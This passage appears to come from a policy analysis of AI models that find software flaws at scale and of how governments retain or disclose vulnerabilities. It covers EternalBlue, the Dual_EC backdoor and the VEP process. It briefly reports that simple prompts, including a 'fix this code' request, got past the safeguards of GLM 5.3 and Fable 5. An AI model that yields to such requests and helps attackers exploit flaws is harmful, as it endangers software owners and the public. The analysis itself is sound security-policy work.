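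But a finite number of flaws can still be very large. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that when Anthropic set agents to search 15 open-source projects, separate agents found 21 flaws, while a group that shared its findings found 266. An owner who stopped after the first search would have missed most of them. Epoch AI (2026) found that major organizations published around 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview. The counts don't yet show the supply running out. Firefox still had an unpublished flaw for GLM 5.3 to use in the autumn, months after the big scan. Developers also keep adding new code, and with it new flaws, so owners have to keep scanning.

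The opposing argument is that, in the meantime, attackers can have the advantage for years if people repair software slowly and some owners never update it. The strongest evidence is the backlog in open-source software. By May 22, Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough. By November, a patch was still known for only about 12% of reported flaws.

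Owners of home routers and cameras rarely think about updates. Mosk found that most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products were in such devices, which criminals gather into large networks of infected machines. In half of the cases, the first evidence of an attack came at least 175 days after the flaw became public. Some of that delay is slow detection, but it also suggests that old flaws in these devices stay useful to attackers for a long time. The makers of many of these devices can't use Anthropic's models to find flaws before attackers do.

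Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the release of GLM 5.3 did not lead to a disaster. If attackers had a decisive advantage in the meantime, it should have led to one. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the wrong hands "would be an actual disaster". Lambert considers GLM 5.3 about as capable as Mythos, but saw little public evidence of change more than a month after anyone could download it. Finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

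What some people called "Black October" followed, with a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, and more reports of hacking. Lambert still mostly stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming. Two months is also a short test, since attackers may take longer to adopt a new tool, and victims may take longer still to notice.

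Other defenses, such as law enforcement, can work while a patch is missing. Anthropic's chief executive has warned that AI agents might soon build a network of hijacked machines able to take over the internet. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that the warning came with no explanation of how such a network would survive or escape law enforcement (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*).

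Both sides can be right about different products. An automatically updated browser from a wealthy company may become much safer within a few years, but a ten-year-old router that doesn't get updated will not, even if the latest version of its software has few flaws.

### How long a head start lasts

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get a similar one elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the British government's estimate of that delay. The Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched a leading closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. Open-weight models released during most of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2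 performed about as well as a four-month-old American model.

GLM 5.3 followed two months later. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities and at first gave it only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, and Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Epoch AI rated GLM 5.3 lower. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The estimates depend on which tests a group uses, but all of them give defenders less than a year.

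Price narrows the gap further. A long attack on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the same money. If a cheap model succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, told CyberScoop that cheaper models given more time now sometimes overtake the leading ones, whereas half a year earlier an open-source model would have got lost in a complex task. Repetition doesn't help when a model gets stuck at the same step every time, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far through the network as the Opus models.

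Defenders have to fit their work into those four to seven months. By Mosk's figures, before Glasswing began, its members shipped fixes within 90 days for only 28% of the flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative. At that speed, a large company can find a batch of flaws and fix many of them before attackers catch up, but its customers have little time to install the patches. An unpaid maintainer with a long queue may not fix as many in time.

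To benefit from the head start, defenders also need access to the model. Glasswing gave its members a model that attackers didn't have. The June order took Fable 5 away from both attackers and defenders, so defenders who relied on it also lost time while the order was in force.

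## The flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret

Spy agencies may already know about some of the flaws that defenders hope to repair with AI. An agency that discovers a zero-day can tell the software's maker, who can then fix it for everyone, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into computers abroad. A flaw that a government keeps for its own use is called a retained vulnerability. The United States, Britain and China all have rules about this choice, written before AI models could find thousands of flaws.

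### Three meanings of "NSA backdoor"

People use the phrase "NSA backdoor" for three things. The agency may have found an accidental flaw and kept it secret. It may have arranged for a weakness to be put into a product or a technical standard. Or a company may be giving the government access because a legal order requires it.

A backdoor, in the strict sense, is a weakness that someone planted and hid. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) blurs the distinction between backdoors and accidental flaws when it claims, without giving evidence, that a number of the flaws Mythos found were not bugs but "nation-state exploits built over decades". Even if an agency had been exploiting one of those flaws for years, the flaw could have begun as a programmer's mistake.

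A government doesn't need a software flaw when a legal order gives it access. A 1994 US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires phone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can direct American internet companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The companies know about this access and no patch would remove it, so an AI model that is good at finding flaws makes little difference to it. Outsiders can still gain such access. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that hackers linked to China had broken into American phone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

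### EternalBlue, a flaw the NSA kept

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows shared files over a network. It let an attacker run code on a vulnerable machine without a password or any action by the user. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and one compared it to "fishing with dynamite" because it brought in so much intelligence.

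The NSA then lost control of EternalBlue. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that appeared to be the NSA's. The first batch included an exploit for Cisco firewalls, one that Fortune (2016) described as an NSA-linked zero-day. According to the *Post*, the NSA warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

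On May 12, someone released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded payment and used EternalBlue to spread by itself to other machines. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

The evidence that the NSA built and kept EternalBlue is very strong, although the agency has never publicly confirmed it. Microsoft's president wrote within days of the attack that the exploit had come from the NSA, and former employees described using it. The five-year figure is less certain because it comes from unnamed sources. There is no public evidence that the NSA planted the flaw.

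It is harder to say how much of the damage to blame on the NSA's silence. WannaCry struck two months after the patch came out, so many victims could have avoided it by updating. But if the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, owners would have had five years to update instead of two months, and the Shadow Brokers would have had a much less dangerous tool to publish.

### Dual_EC, a weakness the NSA probably built in

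Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the secret keys. The NSA did much of the work on Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers, and NIST, the US standards agency, approved it in 2006.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points mathematicians can add together. Adding P to itself *s* times gives the point *s*P. A computer can easily calculate *s*P from *s* and P, but for large numbers nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from P and *s*P.

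The generator holds a secret number, *s*. In each round it calculates the point *s*Q and releases most of its first coordinate as "random" output. It also calculates the point *s*P, whose first coordinate becomes the secret for the next round. An outsider who sees the output should learn nothing about the next secret.

But suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. The output leaves out only 16 bits of the coordinate, so this person can try all 65,536 possibilities and recover the point *s*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives

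*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P,

and the first coordinate of *s*P is the next secret. The person can check each guess against the next output, and can then predict everything the generator will produce. For anyone who doesn't know *d*, the generator is not open to this attack.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing *d*, and no one could have told from P and Q whether it did. Better evidence came in 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents describing a program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". The *New York Times* reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had made Dual_EC the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract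 with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product. NIST advised against using Dual_EC and later removed it from the standard.

Dual_EC therefore certainly could contain a backdoor, and the NSA very likely meant it to. Nobody has shown publicly that the agency holds *d* or has used it. In 2015 the NSA's research director called the agency's continued support for Dual_EC after 2007 "regrettable", but did not admit that the weakness was deliberate.

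A planted weakness can also benefit someone other than whoever planted it. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Juniper used a version of Dual_EC with its own Q, and outside researchers found that an intruder had replaced that Q. Whoever chose the new Q could probably decrypt traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect.

### How the US government decides

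The American procedure is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. "Equities" means the interests that agencies have in a flaw, such as using it to spy or protecting hospitals from it. The government has had a written policy since 2010 and released a redacted copy after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it (U.S. government, 2015). Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, published the current charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked its release to concern about the government hoarding exploits and losing control of them.

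A flaw qualifies if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter then sets out these steps.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency that has the flaw describes it and recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
| Notice | The secretariat, which the NSA runs, alerts the other agencies | One business day |
| Response | Agencies with an interest agree or object | Five business days |
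| Discussion | Objectors and the submitting agency look for a compromise | Seven business days |
| Decision | If they fail, the Equities Review Board seeks consensus and otherwise votes | The board meets monthly |
| Appeal | An agency that disagrees can take the case to the National Security Council's policy process | None stated |
| Disclosure | The submitting agency usually tells the maker | Seven business days, where possible |
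| Review | The board looks again at any flaw the government has kept | Every year |

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department, and the FBI through Justice.

The charter lists questions for officials to consider. For defense, they ask how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker would fix it and owners would install the fix. They also ask how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, military operations or police work, and whether another method would do. Finally, they consider how much it would damage relations with companies and allies if it came out that the government had known about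 the flaw.

If an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a Russian-made program that almost nobody in the United States uses, keeping it secret exposes few Americans, so the case for secrecy is fairly strong. A flaw in Windows strengthens the case for both secrecy and disclosure, because it would open far more foreign computers and also leave far more American ones exposed. The charter gives no formula for comparing the benefit with the risk, although it states that disclosure is clearly in the national interest in "the vast majority of cases".

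Some flaws never reach the board for a vote. The charter exempts those covered by agreements with partners or connected to sensitive operations, with details in a classified annex. The agency that holds such a flaw reports it to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are. Bad settings and products designed without security features don't count as vulnerabilities for this purpose.

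An agency can use a flaw without knowing enough about it to disclose it. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it could not submit the flaw to the review process, because its contract covered the use of the method but not the technical details.

The executive branch can also change the process whenever it likes. "This is policy not law," Andi Wilson, an analyst at the think tank New America, said in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). But a law the U.S. Congress passed in 2019 requires agencies to tell the intelligence committees when they change how they submit flaws, and requires the Director of National Intelligence to send the committees a classified report every year.

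### What the disclosure figures leave out

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. It added that the makers had already fixed some of the rest before it could tell them. The percentage doesn't show how serious the undisclosed flaws were, and a single flaw like EternalBlue can matter more than dozens of minor ones.

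The first annual count to become public covers fiscal year 2023. According to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) that year. Twenty-nine were new submissions, and the other ten were from earlier years and had been reconsidered by its review board.

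Those ten indicate that the annual review sometimes leads to disclosure. They also indicate that the government had known about a quarter or so of the flaws disclosed that year since an earlier year, presumably without warning the makers.

The U.S. government reported that it disclosed 39 software flaws in 2023, but the public count doesn't include how many it kept. If agencies had submitted 43 flaws for review, 39 disclosures would be about 91%, but if they had submitted 400, it would be less than 10%. According to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the classified version of the report includes the number submitted and the number excluded from review. Dark Reading reported in 2017 that the government would publish how many flaws it retained, but the charter promises only the statistics that the official in charge considers appropriate.

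The appendix also gives the number of disclosed flaws that makers are known to have patched. For 2023, it was "unknown".

### How Britain and China do it

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, published its process for deciding whether to disclose flaws in November 2018. As in the United States, the default is to disclose. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies first consider each flaw. If they can't agree to disclose it, it goes to an Equity Board, and the hardest cases go to a committee under the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that defends British networks. British officials also review retained flaws at least once a year, as their American counterparts do. They can exempt some flaws from the process, including those in software its maker no longer supports.

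Britain and the United States differ mainly in who decides. In Britain, an official whose job is defense decides, but that official works for the spy agency. The American board includes departments that do no spying, such as Commerce and Treasury, though the NSA handles the paperwork.

The British and American processes deal with flaws the government already knows about, while China's rule, which took effect in September 2021, tells the government about flaws that other people have found. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, usually long before a patch is ready. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before there is a fix, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker.

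The government seems to take these duties seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4Shell flaw and told the American foundation that maintains the affected logging software. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

There is good evidence that China's security services can get the reports. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares them with a national response center, whose partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Western governments say the spy agency runs many of the country's hacking operations.

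The evidence that the agency uses the reports for attacks is weaker. Microsoft found that hackers based in China had used more zero-days in the rule's first year, and thought the rule was a likely reason. But the hackers may simply have become better at finding flaws, or Microsoft may have become better at catching them. Nobody has publicly traced a flaw from a company's mandatory report to a Chinese attack. It would be surprising if an agency with this access never used it, but that is an inference from motive and opportunity.

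### The case for keeping flaws and the case against

Agencies keep flaws secret because they need ways into the computers of foreign governments, weapons programs and terrorist groups. If they disclose a flaw, they give up the access it gave them, and the United States can't count on China or Russia to disclose theirs in return.

Supporters of keeping flaws secret also point to police work. As more messages become unreadable in transit, investigators have to read them on the phone or computer itself, and they need a flaw to get in. Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, made a similar argument in an essay that Fortune quoted, writing that American intelligence efforts would "run into quicksand" without heavy investment in such abilities. This "lawful hacking" has an advantage over requiring every phone maker to build in access for the police, because it uses a weakness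 that already exists and targets one suspect at a time, while built-in access would weaken every phone.

The objection is that everyone's phone has the same weakness, so when police keep it secret to use against one suspect, everyone else's phone stays unpatched too. Criminals or another country's spies may find the same flaw, and the agency may never learn that they have.

Secret exploits also leak, sometimes because an insider sells them. Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defense company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and a few allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Over about three years, he had taken at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker that openly names the Russian government as one of its customers. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors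 put the company's loss at $35 million.

The case shows that even a perfect review board could not keep a stockpile safe, because contractors hold some of the exploits. According to the *Washington Post*, Azimuth Security, which later became part of Trenchant, unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone. It is not publicly known whether the government had reviewed any of the flaws behind the eight stolen components.

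The Trenchant case doesn't prove that governments should disclose every flaw. A flaw that an agency uses for six months against an important target and then discloses carries much less risk than one it keeps for five years, because over time more people handle the exploit and others have more chances to find the flaw.

### What changes when a model finds flaws by the thousand

Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command now at the consulting firm PwC, expected Mythos Preview to reopen this debate. In Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026), Adamski predicted "a real equity conversation". Adamski said Americans will have to be able to defend their own critical infrastructure against any flaw they exploit in an adversary's network.

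This was already true of EternalBlue, but there are now many more flaws. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found about 23,000 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The American process disclosed 39 in a year. If an agency submitted 1,000 flaws and the board's ten members each spent an hour on every flaw, the review would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working full time for a year. The board would have to decide in batches or let a model sort the flaws.

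The answers to the charter's questions change too. Because rival models catch up within months, the government has less reason to think a flaw will stay secret, which favors disclosure. But officials also have to ask whether the maker would fix the flaw, and most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no known patch. An official who wants to keep a flaw secret could argue that an overwhelmed maintainer wouldn't get around to fixing it anyway.

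In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, says he strongly supports the equities process but is disappointed when officials go to the trouble of warning a company and it doesn't hurry to fix the flaw. More reports will make this problem worse unless companies also fix flaws faster.

Private companies now make many of the decisions that the process was designed for. In the same interview, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, called Project Glasswing one of the first attempts by a private company to run its own "almost multinational" equities process. Buchanan advises Anthropic, but the comparison is fair in some ways. Anthropic decides which software to search, which organizations get the model, and in what order maintainers hear about flaws in their software. While it checks and reports the flaws, it holds information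 about thousands that are unpatched, which would be as valuable to a thief as an agency's stockpile. Curry mentions reports that at least one unauthorized group has already accessed Mythos itself.

Anthropic's motive differs from the government's. Anthropic says it aims to get every flaw fixed, so it doesn't face the American board's hardest question, whether to leave people exposed for the sake of intelligence, in the same way. Anthropic has also been more open with its figures than the government, publishing how many flaws it reported and how many have a known patch.

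In Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie still object to leaving such a technology to "the internal judgment of its creators, however well intentioned". Anthropic can change its disclosure policy even more easily than the White House can change the charter, and it does not have to send Congress an annual report.

### When an agency uses a company's model

The NSA has tested Mythos on Microsoft software, and Gizmodo's *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic* cites a *Financial Times* report that the agency is also using the model for offensive operations. It is not public whether the agency would send the board a new Windows flaw it found this way.

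By the charter's wording, an agency should submit a flaw found by an AI model for review. The charter covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, whether a person or a model discovered them. The FBI didn't submit the iPhone flaw because it lacked the technical details, but an agency that runs the model itself can read those details in the output. The FBI's reason could still apply if a contractor ran the model and sold the agency only a finished tool.

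The exemptions could also apply if an agency classified the search as part of a sensitive operation, or if it had an agreement with the AI company that counted as a partner agreement. The annex that would settle this is secret. It is also unclear what Anthropic's engineers at the NSA would be free to do if they saw the model find a serious flaw in a Glasswing member's product.

The government's 2026 rules don't resolve these questions. President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), never mentions the equities process. It does create a voluntary arrangement under which the government can get a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. During that time, the NSA could in principle search widely used software for flaws before the software's makers had the same tool. The order requires "appropriate"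 limits on how the government uses the model but doesn't specify them.

The order also set up a federal clearinghouse for flaws, called Gold Eagle, and tells it to coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains that the clearinghouse reports flaws through the platform CISA already uses for disclosure. *Policy Pulse* (2026) is therefore a little unfair in criticizing the order for not explaining how flaws that machines find will reach defenders. But the law firm Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists as an open question whether the program will share every flaw in the same way. The order gives the NSA a consulting role in setting up the clearinghouse, and contains no rule against an agency using a flaw from it before the maker has a patch. Companies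 take part by choice, unlike in China, so they could stop reporting flaws if they suspected an agency of doing this.

According to ExecutiveGov (2026), a House intelligence bill would pay for wider access to leading AI models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, which would probably lead agencies to find more software flaws. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a section that requires the NSA to evaluate whether the equities process is good enough at identifying "AI vulnerabilities". The bill before the U.S. Congress defines the term as a weakness in an AI system, such as one that lets someone steal the model or tamper with its training data. That definition excludes a flaw that Mythos finds in Windows, so this evaluation would not be the missing review.

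## The argument that agencies fear losing their secret access

Researchers reportedly got past Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to "fix this code". After these reports, some readers suspected that officials worried less about attacks on the United States than about other countries using the model to close the security holes through which American agencies spy on them.

The suspicion appeared in mid-June in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (2026), a thread started by _tk_ on the programmers' forum Hacker News. A commenter called spwa4 thought officials were "worried about someone using Fable 5 to prevent the Feds from attacking others". Another, readred, joked that officials were worried about their old backdoors, and linked to pages about the 1994 wiretap law and the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip whose keys the government would have held. Both commenters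 used pseudonyms and neither gave evidence. The wiretap law is a poor example because no patch could remove the access it requires.

Named writers have argued for parts of the suspicion. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece on Mythos predicted that companies would find and patch exploits that governments had been "sitting on for years", and that intelligence sources would "go dark" as a result. The piece came out before the June order, so it can't explain that order. The cryptographer Matthew Green made a similar prediction in August, but about what agencies would do next.

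The full suspicion requires five claims to be true:

1. Agencies hold secret flaws that are useful to them.
2. AI models will find the same flaws.
3. Software makers and owners will repair them.
4. Officials believed this in June 2026.
5. Officials issued the order to prevent it.

The first claim is not seriously in doubt. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret, and the government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep. Police also depend on flaws, usually through commercial tools. An October 2026 item in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* cites a 404 Media report that Magnet Forensics, the company behind the phone-unlocking tool GrayKey, had found a flaw that gets around an iPhone protection. This protection restarts the phone into a more secure state if nobody uses it for 72 hours. The other four claims need more support.

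### How often two people find the same flaw

The second claim is that someone else may rediscover a flaw an agency has kept secret. Suppose the NSA learned in 2024 that the program that copies visitors' names doesn't check their length. If a student notices the same mistake in 2026 and tells the maker, the NSA loses its access once owners install the patch. If a Chinese agency notices it and says nothing, the NSA keeps its access, but the Chinese agency can now also spy on Americans who run the program.

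Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people independently find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that developed them. It estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in Firefox, Chrome, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It concluded that 15% to 20% of the flaws were found independently by at least two people within a year.

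The studies looked at different kinds of flaw. RAND's exploits are more like an agency's stockpile, because attackers had chosen them for use and may have preferred flaws that others would miss. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported in heavily searched software, often for a reward. RAND's figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet, so it may understate rediscovery. But the suspicion that agencies fear losing their secret access depends on how often flaws are disclosed, not on how often others find them.

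If outsiders disclose a share *r* of the remaining flaws each year, an agency that starts with 100 flaws and adds none has 100 × (1 − *r*)ⁿ left after *n* years. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the agency would have about 84 left after three years (100 × 0.943³).

| Share lost each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94 | 84 | 75 |
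| 20% (top of the range in Herr and colleagues) | 80 | 51 | 33 |
| 50% (assumed, to represent searching with AI) | 50 | 12 or 13 | 3 |

Nobody has measured the rate for a stockpile in 2026, so the 50% is only an assumption. It can be roughly checked against the November survey by Lbath and colleagues, which found that severe flaws at least ten years old were turning up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. If one year of searching now finds as many flaws as 6 to 11 earlier years did, RAND's rate becomes about 30% to 48% a year, so 50% is probably high but not absurd. This assumes that models find an agency's flaws as easily as other old flaws, which may be wrong if the agency picked unusually obscure ones.

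Teams searching with AI sometimes find the same flaws, as AISLE and Anthropic did in OpenSSL. But no public study compares a model's findings with an agency's secret list of flaws. The NSA could make this comparison for the Microsoft products it has tested Mythos on.

The chance that a model will find a flaw an agency secretly uses depends largely on how many flaws there are. An essay in Lawfare's *Cybersecurity & Tech* describes this as the question of whether flaws are "sparse or dense". Suppose a product has 10 flaws, the NSA knows one of them, and a model finds 5 at random. There is a 50% chance that the model finds the NSA's flaw. If the product has 10,000 flaws and the model finds 500, the chance is only 5%.

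Flaws seem to be fairly dense in some large products. ProPublica's reporters Renee Dudley and Doris Burke, whose story appears in Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* archive, saw a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting in May. According to a slide, Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in one month in SharePoint, the company's software for sharing documents. An agency with a single SharePoint flaw might well have kept it through April, but if it relied on that flaw, it would also have had to consider whether the flaw would be found in May or June.

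Agencies can lose old flaws without losing access, because they can use models to find new ones too. An agency that has 100 flaws, loses 50 a year and finds 50 new ones still has 100. The Cipher Brief expects intelligence services to scramble to replace what they lose using their own AI. This would be tiring and expensive, since at a 50% annual loss rate half of the replacements would also be gone within a year.

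### Whether repairs would reach the targets

An agency keeps its access as long as its target runs the vulnerable version. At the Microsoft meeting, a manager said Mythos was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them, and that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws suggests that smaller software makers will struggle even more.

Rob Joyce, who once ran the NSA's hacking unit, discussed this problem well before Mythos. TechCentral.ie's *Former US cyber official says AI-powered vulnerability detection will make things worse* (2025) reports a speech in which Joyce warned that finding flaws was only part of the job. The article describes poorly maintained software as the greatest coming risk. He worried that people would repair too little, which is the opposite of the fear that agencies are suspected of having. Joyce had left government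 by then and may not have spoken for anyone still at the NSA.

The Cipher Brief likewise expects that small hospitals, water utilities and town governments will stay unpatched for years. Its examples are American, but a foreign ministry with an old mail server has the same problem. WannaCry still spread through unpatched computers two months after Microsoft fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. So as targets patch their software, an agency would probably lose access to the most careful ones first, and those may include some of the foreign militaries and spy services it most wants to watch.

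The claim about repairs is therefore partly true. Agencies would lose some valuable access within months and keep other access for years.

### HAWK and weaknesses hidden in encryption

Agencies could also lose access if models find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that Mythos had found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or software update comes from the stated sender. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, which may one day break current methods.

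The attack recovers a signer's secret key. As Green explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), it roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. Breaking a 128-bit scheme takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, while breaking a 64-bit scheme takes about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 quintillion times fewer. Doubling the key sizes would make up for the loss but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main selling point. HAWK was still a candidate for a standard, and nobody had deployed it. The working code ran in a few hours against a weakened version that the designers had published as a challenge.

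Green found it notable, and worrying, that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than the experts who had reviewed HAWK. If an agency had spotted such a weakness in a proposed standard and kept quiet about it, a model might now expose it in the same way. Nothing suggests that this happened with HAWK, or that anyone planted its weakness.

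Dual_EC, the random number generator that the NSA very likely weakened on purpose, would be a different kind of test. A model would have to solve the problem that keeps elliptic-curve encryption safe to calculate *d*, the secret number behind the backdoor, from the two published points, and HAWK is no evidence that it could. But a model could damage the agency's plan without *d* by noticing, as two Microsoft researchers did in 2007, that whoever chose the points might know such a number. A careful company would then avoid the standard.

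Some standards look safer than others. On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that protects most encrypted data. AES scrambles data in at least 10 repeated rounds, and the attack works on a version with 7. Even then, it needs about 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, far too many to be practical. Green thinks ciphers like AES are too messy for extra searching alone to break. Green worries more about public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without sharing a secret first. It depends on a handful of mathematical problems that relatively few people have studied.

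In an October post that Willison quotes, Green estimated a 15% chance that people lose confidence in today's public-key methods. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, is more optimistic and trusts cryptographers' habit of over-engineering.

*Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), by the University of Michigan cryptographer Paul Grubbs, gives a timeline of the NSA's recent interest in who does this research. On December 2 the NSA called for an immediate move to quantum-resistant encryption, citing undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. Two days later the *Financial Times* reported that the agency had asked leading AI companies to pause their cryptographic investigations and leave further work to small teams cooperating with it. OpenAI and Anthropic then said they would withhold their methods and add safeguards to their models.

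Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but argues that the restrictions could end independent research in cryptography, an outcome the NSA has wanted at various times over half a century. Grubbs is a named expert whose claim is close to the forum suspicion, but it concerns cryptography rather than Fable 5, and is more about what the restrictions could do than why officials want them.

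The December request is the best public evidence that an intelligence agency wants to limit what people find with AI. But the NSA also told everyone to stop relying on the affected systems. An agency that mainly wanted to keep exploiting them would have had good reason to say nothing. A defender would also keep an attack secret while people move to something safer.

### Green's warning about mandated backdoors

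Ofonagoro (2026) summarizes the first part of Green's August argument in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*. When encryption kept governments out of suspects' phones and computers, they turned to hacking tools, and a market grew up to supply them. That market needs a steady supply of software flaws, which shrinks if software companies keep using AI to find and patch flaws in their own code.

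Green expects major software to run out of remotely exploitable flaws within about two years. Green thinks this is good in itself but worries that agencies, no longer able to hack their way in, would press companies and lawmakers for built-in access and might get it.

The San Bernardino case shows why the supply of flaws matters to agencies. In 2016 the FBI wanted a court to force Apple to help it unlock an attacker's iPhone. It dropped the demand after an outside company found another way to unlock the phone. With no flaw to buy, the FBI would have had to keep fighting Apple or ask Congress for a new law.

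Built-in access would weaken American systems just as companies were learning to secure them, and foreign spies could find it too. AI models might spot the backdoor, but that would not solve the problem, because the company would already know about it and the law would forbid the company to remove it.

The replies to Green are mostly about whether flaws will run out, and how soon. Kashfi estimated that there are 20 unreported flaws for each reported one, so a product with 100 reported flaws would have another 2,000 unreported. If an agency's secret flaw were as likely as any other to be reported, the agency would have about a 1 in 21 chance of losing it. The estimate favors the "dense" answer, but it is one person's figure and could be far off for any particular product.

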